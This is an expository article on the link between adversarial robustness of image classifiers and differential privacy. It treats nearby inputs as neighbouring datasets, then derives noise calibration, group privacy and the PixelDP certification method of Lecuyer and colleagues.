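# Input-perturbation robustness as differential privacy, with nearby inputs as neighbouring datasets

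## The two definitions: robustness to small input changes and differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much the output of a randomised algorithm can change when one record in its data changes. It lets an organisation publish figures about people without exposing any one of them. According to NIST, the US standards agency, large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have deployed it. Adversarial robustness was developed separately, in machine-learning security. A classifier is robust if small changes to its input cannot change its answer. Both definitions limit how much an output can change when the input changes slightly. If we treat nearby inputs as neighbouring datasets, a proof of differential privacy also yields a proof of robustness.

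### An image and a count

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, shifted the pixel values of a photograph by .007 on the scale that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, uses internally. This shift matches the smallest step an 8-bit image can encode and is too small to see, but it changed GoogLeNet's label from "panda" to "gibbon" (labels from a survey, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019)).

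The direction of each shift matters more than its size. For every pixel value, Goodfellow and colleagues computed whether raising or lowering it would increase the classifier's error, and moved it that way. They argue that this works because neural networks behave almost linearly, so many tiny effects add up. Suppose a unit in the network takes a weighted sum of 100,000 inputs, with weights of average size 0.01. Moving one input by 0.007 changes the sum by only about 0.00007, but moving every input by 0.007 in the direction of its weight's sign increases the sum by 7.

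Suppose an employer can query a health plan's database for the number of its staff who have lupus. On Monday the answer is 417. On Tuesday, after one person joins the company and nothing else changes, the answer is 418. The employer now knows that the new employee has lupus, although it only asked for totals over hundreds of people.

In both cases the output depends too much on a small change in the input. Someone could exploit this by altering the photograph to control its label or, in the opposite direction, by using the two counts to work out what changed in the database.

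### Label robustness

In the usual set-up, a classifier takes an input x, a list of n numbers such as pixel values, and computes a score y_k(x) for each possible label k. The scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The classifier returns the label with the highest score, written f(x). An adversarial example is an input x + α where the change α is small and f(x + α) differs from f(x). This notation is from *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018).

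"Small" needs a measure, and the common ones are the p-norms. The 0-norm counts how many entries of α are not zero (strictly speaking it is not a norm). The 1-norm adds up the absolute sizes of the changes, the 2-norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the ∞-norm is the largest single change. They can disagree badly about which of two changes is the smaller one, as in this case of an image with pixel values between 0 and 1:

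| Change to the image | 0-norm | 1-norm | 2-norm | ∞-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One value moves by 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 values move by 0.007 each | 10,000 | 70 | 0.7 | 0.007 |

A claim of robustness means little without a stated norm, because a change can be small in one norm and large in another. A sticker on a road sign is a small change in the 0-norm because it alters only a few pixels, even if it alters them a lot. A shift in lighting alters every pixel but may still be small in the ∞-norm, if no pixel changes much.

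Fix a norm and a perturbation radius L, the largest distance by which anyone may change the input. A classifier is label-robust at x if

$$f(x+\alpha)=f(x)\quad\text{for every }\alpha\text{ with }\|\alpha\|_p\le L .$$

Robustness at x requires the label with the highest score at x to keep the highest score at every point in the ball of radius L around x. This is hard to verify because the ball holds far more points than anyone can try, so a failed attack doesn't prove robustness. Lecuyer and colleagues describe how attackers broke defences that had looked sound against earlier attacks.

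The robustness definition applies to one input at a time. Researchers normally check it on a test set because they have not agreed on which inputs count as plausible. The definition also does not require the label to be correct, so a classifier that labels every input "panda" is robust at every input, for any radius.

### Differential privacy

A randomised mechanism is an algorithm that maps an input to a probability distribution over outputs and releases a sample from it. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, the journal version of a conference paper of 2006, defined privacy as a property of such a mechanism. In the form now most common, a mechanism M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbouring datasets x and x′ and every set S of possible outputs,

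$$\Pr[M(x)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')\in S]+\delta .$$

The original definition had δ = 0, the case known as pure differential privacy.

Neighbouring datasets are datasets that differ in one record, and authors differ over what that means. For Dwork and colleagues one dataset contains an extra person. Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning*, instead replace one record with another. A replacement amounts to a removal followed by an addition, so a pure guarantee of the extra-person kind carries over with ε doubled. (Other distances can define neighbours too, and robustness will need one.)

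The inequality means that, for any set of outputs S, the probability of S under one dataset is at most e^ε times its probability under the other, plus δ. Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, suggests thinking of S as the "bad outcomes". For a woman deciding whether to let a health survey use her record, S could be all the published results that would lead her insurer to raise her premium. If ε = 0.1, δ = 0.00001 and the chance of a bad outcome is 10% without her record, then with it the chance is at most 0.10 × 1.105 + 0.00001, or about 11.05%. The inequality also holds with x and x′ swapped, so the chance is at least about 9.05%, and her decision has little effect on what the insurer does. With ε = 5, the factor would be 148, and the guarantee would allow a chance of 0.5% to become 74%.

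The exact lupus count fails this test. Let S contain only the number 418. The count falls in S with probability 1 on Tuesday's data and 0 on Monday's, so the test requires 1 ≤ e^ε × 0 + δ, which is false for every ε unless δ is 1. The arithmetic is the same if "gibbon" replaces 418 and the two photographs replace the two datasets. A deterministic mechanism passes only if it returns the same output for all data, which is why differential privacy needs randomness. A deterministic classifier can still be label-robust at many inputs, because label robustness concerns the ball around one point, while differential privacy covers every pair of neighbours.

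δ deserves more suspicion than its size suggests. Mironov distinguishes two ways in which the guarantee can fail with probability δ: the protection may weaken by degrees, or the secret may come out entirely, and the pair (ε, δ) does not reveal which. An example from Dwork and colleagues shows the bad case. Let a mechanism publish each record in full, independently, with probability δ. Adding one person changes the probability of any set of outputs by at most δ, so the mechanism satisfies the inequality even with ε = 0. Yet with a million records and δ = 0.00001 it exposes about ten people on every run. Hence the standard advice to keep δ far below one divided by the number of records.

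### Sensitivity, and how much noise to add

The simplest way to make a computation private is to add random noise to its result. How much noise depends on the function's sensitivity, the most that its output can move per unit of change in its input:

$$\Delta_{p,q}=\max_{x\neq x'}\frac{\|g(x)-g(x')\|_q}{\|x-x'\|_p}.$$

Here the p-norm measures the change in the input and the q-norm measures the change in the output. For datasets, the unit of change is one record. A count has sensitivity 1, because one more person raises it by at most 1. A total of salaries has no finite sensitivity unless the salaries are capped. In the formulas below, Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the sensitivities with the output measured in the 1-norm and the 2-norm. The formulas apply to inputs one unit apart. Protecting inputs up to L units apart requires multiplying the sensitivity by L.

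The Laplace mechanism adds noise y with density

$$h(y)=\frac{1}{2\lambda}\,e^{-|y|/\lambda},\qquad \lambda=\frac{\Delta_1}{\varepsilon},$$

independently to each output. The noise has standard deviation √2·Δ₁/ε, and the mechanism is differentially private with δ = 0. The proof is short enough to do on the lupus count. The density of publishing a number t is h(t − 417) on Monday and h(t − 418) on Tuesday. The distances from t to 417 and to 418 differ by at most 1, so the two densities differ by a factor of at most e^(1/λ), which is e^ε. Adding up over all the numbers t in a set S gives the inequality. With ε = 0.1 the standard deviation is about 14. The employer might see 409 on Monday and 425 on Tuesday, and can conclude very little about the new colleague, while the health plan still publishes a total that is usually within a few per cent of the truth.

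The Gaussian mechanism adds normally distributed noise instead, with standard deviation

$$\sigma=\frac{\Delta_2\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}.$$

Gaussian noise never achieves δ = 0, because the ratio between two shifted bell curves grows without limit in the tail, so no single factor e^ε bounds it for every output. For one count, it also has a larger standard deviation than Laplace noise, about 48 against 14 when ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001. But Gaussian noise can be smaller when there are many outputs. If a function returns 1,000 numbers and one record can change each of them by 1, then Δ₁ is 1,000 but Δ₂ is only about 32. With the same ε and δ, Laplace noise would need a standard deviation of about 14,100 on each number, and Gaussian noise about 1,530.

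The classical Gaussian formula comes with a condition that is easy to lose: ε must be at most 1. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, proved that this is more than caution on the part of its inventors. For large ε the noise that privacy requires shrinks no faster than 1/√ε, whereas the formula shrinks it like 1/ε and must eventually prescribe too little. They also found the exact condition, valid for every ε. Gaussian noise gives (ε, δ)-differential privacy if and only if

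$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta_2}{2\sigma}-\frac{\varepsilon\sigma}{\Delta_2}\right)-e^{\varepsilon}\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta_2}{2\sigma}-\frac{\varepsilon\sigma}{\Delta_2}\right)\le\delta ,$$

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t. Try the classical formula at ε = 10 and δ = 0.00001. It gives σ ≈ 0.48·Δ₂, and for that σ the left side comes to about 0.000023, more than twice the promised δ. Within its proper range the old formula errs the other way and adds more noise than necessary. In Balle and Wang's experiments the exact calibration removed at least a third of the variance.

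### Rényi divergence

A single Gaussian mechanism satisfies a whole curve of (ε, δ) pairs, and quoting one of them throws away information about the rest. Mironov proposed measuring the gap between the two output distributions directly, with the Rényi divergence of order α > 1:

$$D_\alpha(P\,\|\,Q)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\,\ln\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\!\left[\left(\frac{P(z)}{Q(z)}\right)^{\alpha}\right].$$

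The order α sets how heavily the divergence weighs outcomes that are much more likely under P than under Q. Suppose one output has probability 1% under P and 0.01% under Q, and the remaining probability falls on one other output. As α approaches 1, the divergence becomes the average of the log-ratio under P (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), which here is about 0.04, so the two distributions look alike on average. At order 2 it is 0.68. As α goes to infinity, only the largest ratio of P's probability to Q's counts, and the divergence is ln 100, or 4.6. A bound of ε at infinite order is pure differential privacy. The divergence never falls as the order rises, so a bound at a high order also holds at every lower one.

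For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, two outputs whose means are a distance d apart have a divergence of order α equal to αd²/(2σ²). This is finite for every finite α but grows without limit as α increases.

The same measure applies to a randomised classifier, which maps an image to a probability distribution over labels. Pinot, Yger and colleagues (2019), in *A unified view on differential privacy and robustness to adversarial examples*, use it to express both properties as the requirement that close inputs produce close output distributions. This version of robustness concerns distributions, so proving that a single label stays the same takes a further argument.

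### What counts as the input

"Input" is ambiguous here because a classifier involves two computations. Training takes the whole training set and produces the model's weights. Prediction takes a query, such as one photograph, and uses the fixed weights to produce scores.

In Pillutla and colleagues' work on differentially private learning, the mechanism is the training algorithm. Its input is the training set, where a record is usually one example, and its output is the weights. The guarantee is that replacing one record hardly changes the distribution of the weights. Lecuyer and colleagues instead treat prediction as the mechanism, with the query image as the database and its pixels as the records. They call this use of differential privacy "completely different and orthogonal" to protecting the training set.

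Differentially private training and robust predictions are separate guarantees, and neither implies the other. A network trained with differential privacy can still misclassify a slightly altered photograph of a panda as a gibbon, because the privacy guarantee applies to the weights learned from neighbouring training sets and doesn't limit how a given set of weights classifies two similar photographs. A network with robust predictions may still have weights that reveal the photographs it was trained on. Attackers can also tamper with the data before training, but most work that derives robustness from differential privacy addresses changes to the query, with the weights fixed and two versions of the same photograph as the neighbouring inputs.

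## Before 2018: from datasets that differ in one record to inputs within a radius

The privacy inequality compares a mechanism's output distributions on two neighbouring datasets, and researchers choose which datasets count as neighbours for each application. Casacuberta, Shoemate and colleagues (2022), in *Widespread Underestimation of Sensitivity in Differentially Private Libraries*, make this choice an explicit parameter. They define privacy with respect to a distance d between datasets and call two datasets neighbours if d is at most 1. They use four such distances, which differ in whether the order of the records matters and whether the size of the dataset is public. For models trained on people's emails or messages, Pillutla and colleagues recommend a coarser relation, in which neighbouring datasets differ in all the examples from one user.

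A bad choice of neighbour relation can make the guarantee worthless. *Composition in Differential Privacy for General Granularity Notions* (Guerra-Balboa, Miranda-Pascual and colleagues, 2023) allows any symmetric relation and gives an example. If the collection contains all datasets with exactly N records, and neighbours differ by one added or removed record, then no dataset has a neighbour, because adding or removing a record changes the size. The privacy inequality then constrains nothing, and a mechanism that publishes the whole dataset satisfies it with ε = 0.

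### From a count of records to a distance

Standard differential privacy counts the records that differ and ignores by how much. A change in one person's salary from 0 to 1 million gets the same ε as a change from 20,000 to 20,001. In 2013 Chatzikokolakis, Andrés and colleagues, in *Broadening the scope of Differential Privacy using metrics*, replaced the count with an arbitrary metric, meaning a distance that is symmetric, is zero only between identical inputs and obeys the triangle inequality. Their condition, now usually known as metric privacy, is that for all inputs x and x′ and every set S of outputs

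$$\Pr[M(x)\in S]\;\le\;e^{d(x,x')}\,\Pr[M(x')\in S].$$

The distance d here includes the factor ε, so setting d to ε times the number of differing records gives standard differential privacy. The inputs can be elements of any set with a distance defined on it, not only datasets.

One intended use was location privacy. Someone who searches for nearby restaurants on a phone may not mind revealing that he is in Paris, but may well mind revealing that he is at the Moulin Rouge and not in his office. *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy* (2022) explains that under standard differential privacy, if each user submits a single record, any two submissions are neighbours, so a small ε makes all submissions look alike and the collected data close to useless. If the guarantee depends instead on Euclidean distance on the map, two addresses in Paris are hard to tell apart, but Paris can still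 be distinguished from New York.

Smart electricity meters raised a similar problem. In earlier experiments, researchers had used readings taken every two seconds to work out which film a household was watching. Protecting each reading completely would take too much noise, so Chatzikokolakis and colleagues proposed protecting only its exact value.

Protecting inputs only within a radius can require far less noise. In one of their examples, a social network stores registration dates as days since 1 January 2000, up to about 5,000, and publishes the earliest date in some group. Changing one person's date can move the answer by 5,000 days, so Laplace noise needs a scale of 5,000/ε. If each date only needs to be hard to distinguish from dates within five days of it, a scale of 5/ε is enough. This guarantee is weaker, and whether a five-day radius protects people adequately depends on what else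 an attacker knows.

Others had used general distances before. Guerra-Balboa and colleagues credit McSherry with the first formulation of differential privacy in terms of distance, and *Differential Privacy for Relational Algebra* (2012) defined both privacy and sensitivity on a generic metric space. *Geo-Indistinguishability* (2012), which applied them to location, mentions that general distances had also been used in programming languages, to prove programs private piece by piece, and in fair classification, to require that similar people receive similar distributions over outcomes. Applied to images instead of people, this fairness condition is very close to robustness.

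### The reduction

Let d be any distance between inputs, without a factor ε in it, and write r for the perturbation radius. Call a randomised mechanism M robust at radius r if, for all x and x′ in its domain with d(x, x′) ≤ r and every set S of outputs,

$$\Pr[M(x)\in S]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')\in S]+\delta .$$

If x and x′ count as neighbours whenever d(x, x′) ≤ r, the condition is the definition of (ε, δ)-differential privacy for this neighbour relation, so M is (ε, δ)-differentially private. The converse follows in the same way. Pinot and colleagues stated a version of this equivalence for Rényi divergence in 2019. Lecuyer and colleagues define neighbours as inputs at distance 1 or less, which gives the same result once the distance is divided by r.

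The proof is so short because the result follows directly from the definition of robustness. This definition is much stronger than label robustness, which only requires the top label to stay the same around one input.

First, the inequality must hold for every pair of inputs in the domain that lie within r of each other. Checking the neighbourhoods of 10,000 test photographs is not enough, because a single pair elsewhere that violates the inequality breaks the guarantee.

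The inequality must also hold in both directions. Suppose a classifier returns "panda" with certainty on x, but on x′ it returns "panda" with probability 0.7 and "gibbon" with probability 0.3. With the probability for x on the left, the inequality holds for ε = 0.36 and δ = 0, since 1 ≤ 1.43 × 0.7. With the probability for x′ on the left and S = {gibbon}, it becomes 0.3 ≤ e^ε × 0 + δ, so δ must be at least 0.3. This is because anyone choosing between x and x′ who sees "gibbon" knows that the input was x′. Since distance is symmetric, requiring the inequality for all pairs covers both orders, but a proof that always puts the original image on the left covers only one.

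Finally, the two distributions must be close as a whole. If the probability of "panda" falls from 0.99 to 0.51, "panda" is still the top label, but the total probability of the other labels rises from 0.01 to 0.49. With δ = 0, ε must then be at least ln 49, or about 3.9.

Metric privacy with the distance scaled by ε/r implies robustness at radius r with δ = 0. The converse fails because robustness allows the full factor e^ε even between inputs that are almost identical. For example, suppose a mechanism reports whether a pixel is brighter than 0.5 and answers correctly with probability 0.622. The probability of either answer differs by a factor of at most 0.622/0.378, or e^0.5, between any two brightness values, so the mechanism is robust with ε = 0.5 at every radius. But it reaches that factor between brightnesses of 0.4999 and 0.5001, where metric privacy would require a factor close to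 1.

### Which norm gives which attack

To apply the reduction to images, treat each pixel value as a record. The Hamming distance, which counts the records that differ, is then the 0-norm of the change, and standard differential privacy protects against an attacker who may alter one value by any amount. Other norms give other attacks, and privacy researchers had a use for each of these distances before anyone applied them to adversarial examples:

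| Norm | Neighbouring images at radius r | Earlier use in privacy |
|---|---|---|
| 0-norm | differ in at most r values, by any amount | records in a dataset |
| 1-norm | the absolute differences add up to at most r | salaries, registration dates |
| 2-norm | lie within Euclidean distance r | places on a map |
| ∞-norm | no value differs by more than r | smart-meter readings |

Chatzikokolakis and colleagues chose the ∞-norm for smart meters because the electricity company already knows roughly what every reading is, so the guarantee has to cover small changes in all the readings at once. The attack that made a classifier label an image of a panda as a gibbon also changed every pixel value by a small amount.

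The reduction works for all four norms, but the amount of noise required differs. Suppose an attacker may again move each of 10,000 pixel values by 0.007, a change of 70 in the 1-norm and 0.7 in the 2-norm. If we add noise directly to the pixels and want ε = 0.5, Laplace noise needs a scale of 70/0.5, or 140, and Gaussian noise with δ = 0.00001 needs a standard deviation of about 6.8. Both are much larger than a pixel's full range of 1. If the attacker's total change is instead limited to 0.007 in the 2-norm, Gaussian noise needs a standard deviation of only about 0.07.

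### Why a deterministic classifier fails

No amount of training makes an ordinary image classifier satisfy this definition of robustness. Let f be a deterministic classifier that returns at least two different labels on a connected set of inputs, such as all images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Then f is not (ε, δ)-differentially private at any radius r > 0, for any ε and any δ below 1.

We can prove this by moving in a straight line from an image x that f labels "panda" to an image x′ that it labels "gibbon", in steps no longer than r. Since the label changes along the way, some step must go from an image u labelled "panda" to an image v with a different label. The images u and v are neighbours because they are at most r apart. The output falls in S = {panda} with probability 1 on u and 0 on v, so δ must be at least 1, as with the exact lupus count. A guarantee with δ = 1 is useless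 because every mechanism satisfies it.

If the domain is connected but curved, the straight line may leave it, but a chain of short steps between points of the domain still exists. A point is reachable if one can get to it from x in finitely many such steps, each of length at most r. Any point of the domain within r of a reachable point is also reachable. Any unreachable points would therefore form a separate piece more than r away from every reachable point, which is impossible because the domain is connected.

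Retraining can move the boundary between "panda" and "gibbon", but any classifier that outputs both labels has a boundary somewhere, with neighbouring inputs on either side. Certified defences built on differential privacy therefore add noise, so that the inequality provably holds for the noisy mechanism and can be used to prove that a particular label cannot change.

### Group privacy: going beyond the radius

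The guarantee covers pairs within r of each other, but it also limits what can happen between inputs further apart. Suppose x₀, x₁, …, x_k is a chain of inputs from x = x₀ to x′ = x_k in which each step has length at most r. Apply the inequality to the first step, then to the second:

$$\Pr[M(x_0)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(x_1)\in S]+\delta\le e^{2\varepsilon}\Pr[M(x_2)\in S]+(1+e^{\varepsilon})\,\delta .$$

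Each further step multiplies the probability on the right by another e^ε and adds another term to the multiple of δ. After k steps,

$$\Pr[M(x)\in S]\;\le\;e^{k\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')\in S]+\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\,\delta .$$

Group privacy extends the guarantee from one step between neighbours to k steps. The name comes from datasets, where k steps protect a group of k people. If δ = 0, ε becomes kε over k steps, and metric privacy already includes this rule for whole numbers of steps. *A Graph-Based Framework for Extending Metric Differential Privacy Mechanisms* (2026) notes that under Hamming distance the metric definition gives both the standard guarantee and its extension to several records.

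The pure rule also forces a private classifier's output probabilities to change gradually near a boundary. With ε = 0.5, the probability of "panda" can fall by a factor of at most 1.65 per step, so getting from 99% to 1% takes at least ten steps.

If δ is positive, it grows almost as fast as e^(kε) over k steps. If ε is 0.5 and δ is 0.00001 for one step, then after ten steps ε is 5 and δ is about 0.0023. After twenty steps δ is about 0.34, and after twenty-three it exceeds 1, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

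For a known mechanism, calculating the guarantee directly at the larger distance often gives a much tighter bound. For example, suppose the classical formula is used to calibrate Gaussian noise to ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001 at radius r. At distance 10r, Balle and Wang's exact condition gives a δ of about 0.0000013 for ε = 5, more than a thousand times smaller than the 0.0023 from the chain argument. The chain argument gives a looser bound because it must hold for the worst mechanism that satisfies the inequality at each step, and Gaussian noise is far from the worst.

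The argument also works only if a chain exists. Casacuberta and colleagues require the path property, which means that distances are whole numbers and any dataset can be reached from another at distance d in d steps between neighbours. Their four distances between datasets all have this property. Euclidean distance between images is not generally a whole number, but if the domain contains every image with values between 0 and 1, points along the straight line from x to x′ form a chain of k steps, where k is d(x, x′)/r, rounded up.

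If the domain has gaps, a chain of neighbours may not connect every pair of inputs. Let the input be a single pixel that is either black (0) or white (1), with r = 0.1. The two possible inputs are a distance 1 apart, so neither has a neighbour. Publishing the pixel exactly therefore satisfies the definition with ε = δ = 0, as in the example of Guerra-Balboa and colleagues. The impossibility result for deterministic classifiers fails here for the same reason.

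Gaps smaller than the radius only lengthen the chain. An 8-bit pixel has 255 increments between black and white, and a radius of 0.1 covers 25 of them, so a chain from black to white takes eleven steps instead of the ten a continuous pixel would need. Restricting the domain to natural photographs is a bigger problem, because every input in the chain must then be a real photograph. The straight line from a panda to a gibbon passes through blends of the two animals that no camera would produce, and there may be no other chain between them.

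### One pixel, two radii

Let the input be one pixel with a brightness x anywhere in [0, 1], and let the mechanism release x plus Laplace noise. The sensitivity per unit of change is 1. For r = 0.1 and ε = 0.5 the noise needs a scale of

$$\lambda=\frac{r}{\varepsilon}=\frac{0.1}{0.5}=0.2 ,$$

which is a standard deviation of about 0.28. Compare the inputs 0.5 and 0.6, and let S be all outputs of 0.6 or more. On the brighter pixel, the output falls in S with probability 0.5. On the darker pixel the noise has to exceed 0.1, which has probability ½e^(−0.1/0.2), or about 0.303. The ratio is 1.65, exactly e^0.5, so the guarantee holds with nothing to spare.

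Suppose the noise stays the same and the radius rises to 0.2, so that 0.5 and 0.7 are neighbouring inputs. The probability of an output of 0.7 or more is 0.5 for input 0.7 and ½e^(−0.2/0.2), or about 0.184, for input 0.5. Their ratio is 2.72, which is e^1, so doubling the radius has doubled ε from 0.5 to 1, as group privacy gives for two steps. The formula in Lecuyer and colleagues' paper also doubles ε, although they write that an attack twice as big will "halve" it. No analysis can give a smaller ε for this noise, because Casacuberta and colleagues prove that Laplace noise gives ε-differential privacy only if its scale is at least the sensitivity divided by ε. To keep ε at 0.5 with the larger radius, the scale has to rise to 0.4.

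A black pixel and a white one are ten steps of 0.1 apart, so ε is 5 and the ratio can reach 148. Someone who sees the noisy value and guesses "white" whenever it is above 0.5 will be right about 96% of the time. The Hamming distance would require ε = 0.5 for this difference too, which takes a noise scale of 2, ten times the original.

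## 2018: PixelDP uses a privacy guarantee to certify predictions

By early 2018 researchers could prove that no change to an input within a given radius would alter a classifier's label, but only for small networks. Lecuyer and colleagues extended such proofs to a large network by making part of the prediction differentially private. They released the work in 2018 and presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2019.

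### Certified defences in early 2018

Most defences at the time had no proof of robustness, and stronger attacks kept breaking them. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) notes that many of the defences submitted to one leading machine-learning conference were broken before the review period ended. A certificate is a proof that no change within the perturbation radius alters the label of a particular input, so no later attack can overturn it.

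Finding the exact worst change took too long. According to *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018), exact methods could need several hours for one image, even on a network with a few hundred hidden units. Both groups therefore computed an upper limit on the harm that any attack could do. Some robust images fail a test based on this limit, but no image that passes has an adversarial example within the radius.

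Raghunathan and colleagues handled networks with one hidden layer. Their network misclassified 4.2% of the test images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and they proved that an attacker who may change every pixel by up to 0.1 could not push the error above 35%. Wong and Kolter's method also works for deeper networks built from ReLUs, units that return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The kink at zero makes the set of outputs that an attacker can reach hard to search. Wong and Kolter enclosed each unit's kink in a triangle, which gives a larger but convex set, and then checked that no point in the larger set changes the label. For the same attack on MNIST, they proved that the error could not exceed 5.8%.

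Computing the triangles is slow because it takes a pass through the network for every input value and more passes for the units inside. Training the MNIST network took about five hours, between a hundred and a thousand times as long as normal training. An MNIST image has 784 values, while a photograph from ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs with 1,000 labels, has 268,203 at the size Lecuyer and colleagues used. Wong and Kolter called their computation "completely infeasible" at that scale.

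*Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018) then made the computation grow in proportion to the number of hidden units instead of its square. This was enough for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images with ten labels, but not for ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the method guaranteed an error of at most 36.4% for changes of up to 2/255 per value. In February 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* still described scaling to ImageNet as a problem for every method that certified a neural network directly.

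### A bound on the average score

All these methods track a perturbation through the network, so they depend on the network's size and the units it contains. Lecuyer and colleagues add enough noise to the image, or to the output of an early layer, to make the noisy values differentially private for images within the perturbation radius L. Further processing by the rest of the network cannot weaken this guarantee, so the proof works for a network of any size. They named the method PixelDP, for pixel-level differential privacy.

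Let A(x) be the list of scores from one run of the network on x with fresh noise, and let A_k(x) be the score for label k. Because the scores change from run to run, and the top label may change with them, PixelDP returns the label with the highest expected score E[A_k(x)], averaged over all possible draws of the noise. This makes it a smoothed classifier. Each noisy run is differentially private, but the returned label is not, because the expected scores are fixed for a given x and so the label is deterministic, as in an ordinary classifier. To prove robustness, Lecuyer and colleagues needed a lemma showing that if a single run is private, the expected scores are stable under small changes to x.

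Suppose a mechanism A returns one number between 0 and b and is (ε, δ)-differentially private for inputs within L of each other. Then for any two such inputs x and x′,

$$\mathbb{E}[A(x)]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}[A(x')]+b\,\delta .$$

The proof uses a standard way of writing an average. If a random number is never negative, its average equals the area under the curve that shows, for each threshold t, the probability of exceeding t. For example, a score that is 0.2 half of the time and 0.8 the other half exceeds every t below 0.2 with probability 1 and every t from 0.2 to 0.8 with probability 0.5. The area is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.5, which is the average. For each t, the outputs above t form a set S, so the privacy inequality applies to it:

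$$\mathbb{E}[A(x)]=\int_0^b \Pr[A(x)>t]\,dt\;\le\;\int_0^b\Big(e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[A(x')>t]+\delta\Big)dt\;=\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}[A(x')]+b\,\delta .$$

The limit b matters because the privacy inequality allows an extra δ at every threshold between 0 and b. For example, a mechanism might always return 0 on x′, but on x return b with probability δ and 0 otherwise. It satisfies the inequality with ε = 0, and its average outputs on x and x′ differ by exactly bδ. Without an upper limit on the output, a tiny δ could shift the average by any amount.

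An earlier version of Lecuyer and colleagues' paper stated the lemma incorrectly for outputs that can be negative. For example, a mechanism that always returns −1 is perfectly private, but with ε = 1 and δ = 0 the inequality would give −1 ≤ −2.72, which is false. The corrected version splits the output into a positive and a negative part and bounds each separately. Classification scores lie between 0 and 1, so the mistake did not affect the results for classifiers.

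### The certificate

Let k be the label with the highest average score on the image x, and let x′ be any image within L of x. Scores are at most 1, so b = 1. Applying the lemma from x to x′ limits how far the average for k can fall, and applying it from x′ to x limits how far the average for another label i can rise:

$$\mathbb{E}[A_k(x')]\ge\frac{\mathbb{E}[A_k(x)]-\delta}{e^{\varepsilon}},\qquad \mathbb{E}[A_i(x')]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}[A_i(x)]+\delta .$$

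The label stays the same if the lower limit for k is above the upper limit for every other label. Multiplying through by e^ε turns this into a condition on x alone:

$$\mathbb{E}[A_k(x)]\;>\;e^{2\varepsilon}\max_{i\neq k}\mathbb{E}[A_i(x)]+(1+e^{\varepsilon})\,\delta .$$

If the averages at x satisfy this condition, no image within L of x gets a different label. The factor is e^(2ε) rather than e^ε because the attacker may lower the top score and raise another label's at the same time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a general textbook on deep learning theory, derives the same certificate from the same lemma.

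Lecuyer and colleagues used ε = 1 and δ = 0.05 in their experiments. Suppose there are only two labels, "panda" with average score p and "gibbon" with 1 − p. The condition becomes

$$p\;>\;7.389\,(1-p)+3.718\times 0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\;>\;\frac{7.389+0.186}{8.389}\approx 0.903 .$$

At p = 0.903, the lower limit on the score for "panda" on x′ is (0.903 − 0.05)/2.718, and the upper limit on the score for "gibbon" is 2.718 × 0.097 + 0.05. Both are about 0.314. The two scores cannot both be at these limits, because they must add up to 1. Using that fact would lower the threshold to about 0.834.

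With more labels, the top score can be much lower, as long as no other label gets much of the rest. For example, a top score of 0.6 is enough if every other label scores below (0.6 − 0.186)/7.389, or about 0.056.

A δ of 0.05 would be far too large for protecting people's data, but PixelDP's certificates remain valid at that value. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so if the mechanism behaves in the worst possible way with probability 0.05, this moves the average score by at most 0.05. The certification condition allows for this through the term (1 + e^ε)δ. If the average scores satisfy the condition, the label is certain to stay the same, whatever δ is.

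### Estimating the averages

No formula gives the average scores of a deep network with noise in it. PixelDP estimates them by the Monte Carlo method: it runs the network n times on the same image, each time with fresh noise, and averages the scores. Hoeffding's inequality limits the error of such an estimate. With K labels and a chosen confidence η, all K estimates lie within

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2K}{1-\eta}}$$

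of the true averages with probability at least η. PixelDP subtracts this margin from the estimate for the top label, adds it to the estimates for all the others, and puts the results into the certificate condition. The certificate then holds with probability at least η. Only the sampling can make it wrong, and more runs reduce that risk as far as one likes. An attacker can raise the chance of a false certificate only by submitting the same altered image many times or by taking control of the random numbers.

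With ten labels, 300 runs and η = 95%, the margin is about 0.10, which is too wide to certify any prediction at ε = 1 and δ = 0.05. Even with estimates of 1 for the top label and 0 for the rest, the condition would require 0.90 to exceed 7.389 × 0.10 + 0.186, which is about 0.92. Halving the margin takes four times as many runs.

Lecuyer and colleagues had two ways around this. One was to use empirical Bernstein bounds instead of Hoeffding's inequality, because they are narrower when the scores vary little from run to run. The other was to replace the scores in each run with a vote, 1 for the top label and 0 for all others. Votes can be bounded with the Clopper–Pearson interval, which comes from the exact distribution of a count. If all 300 runs vote for the same label, the interval puts that label's average at about 0.98 or higher and every other label's at about 0.02 or lower, which easily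 meets the condition. Voting certified more images in their tests, although the voting network did slightly worse under actual attack.

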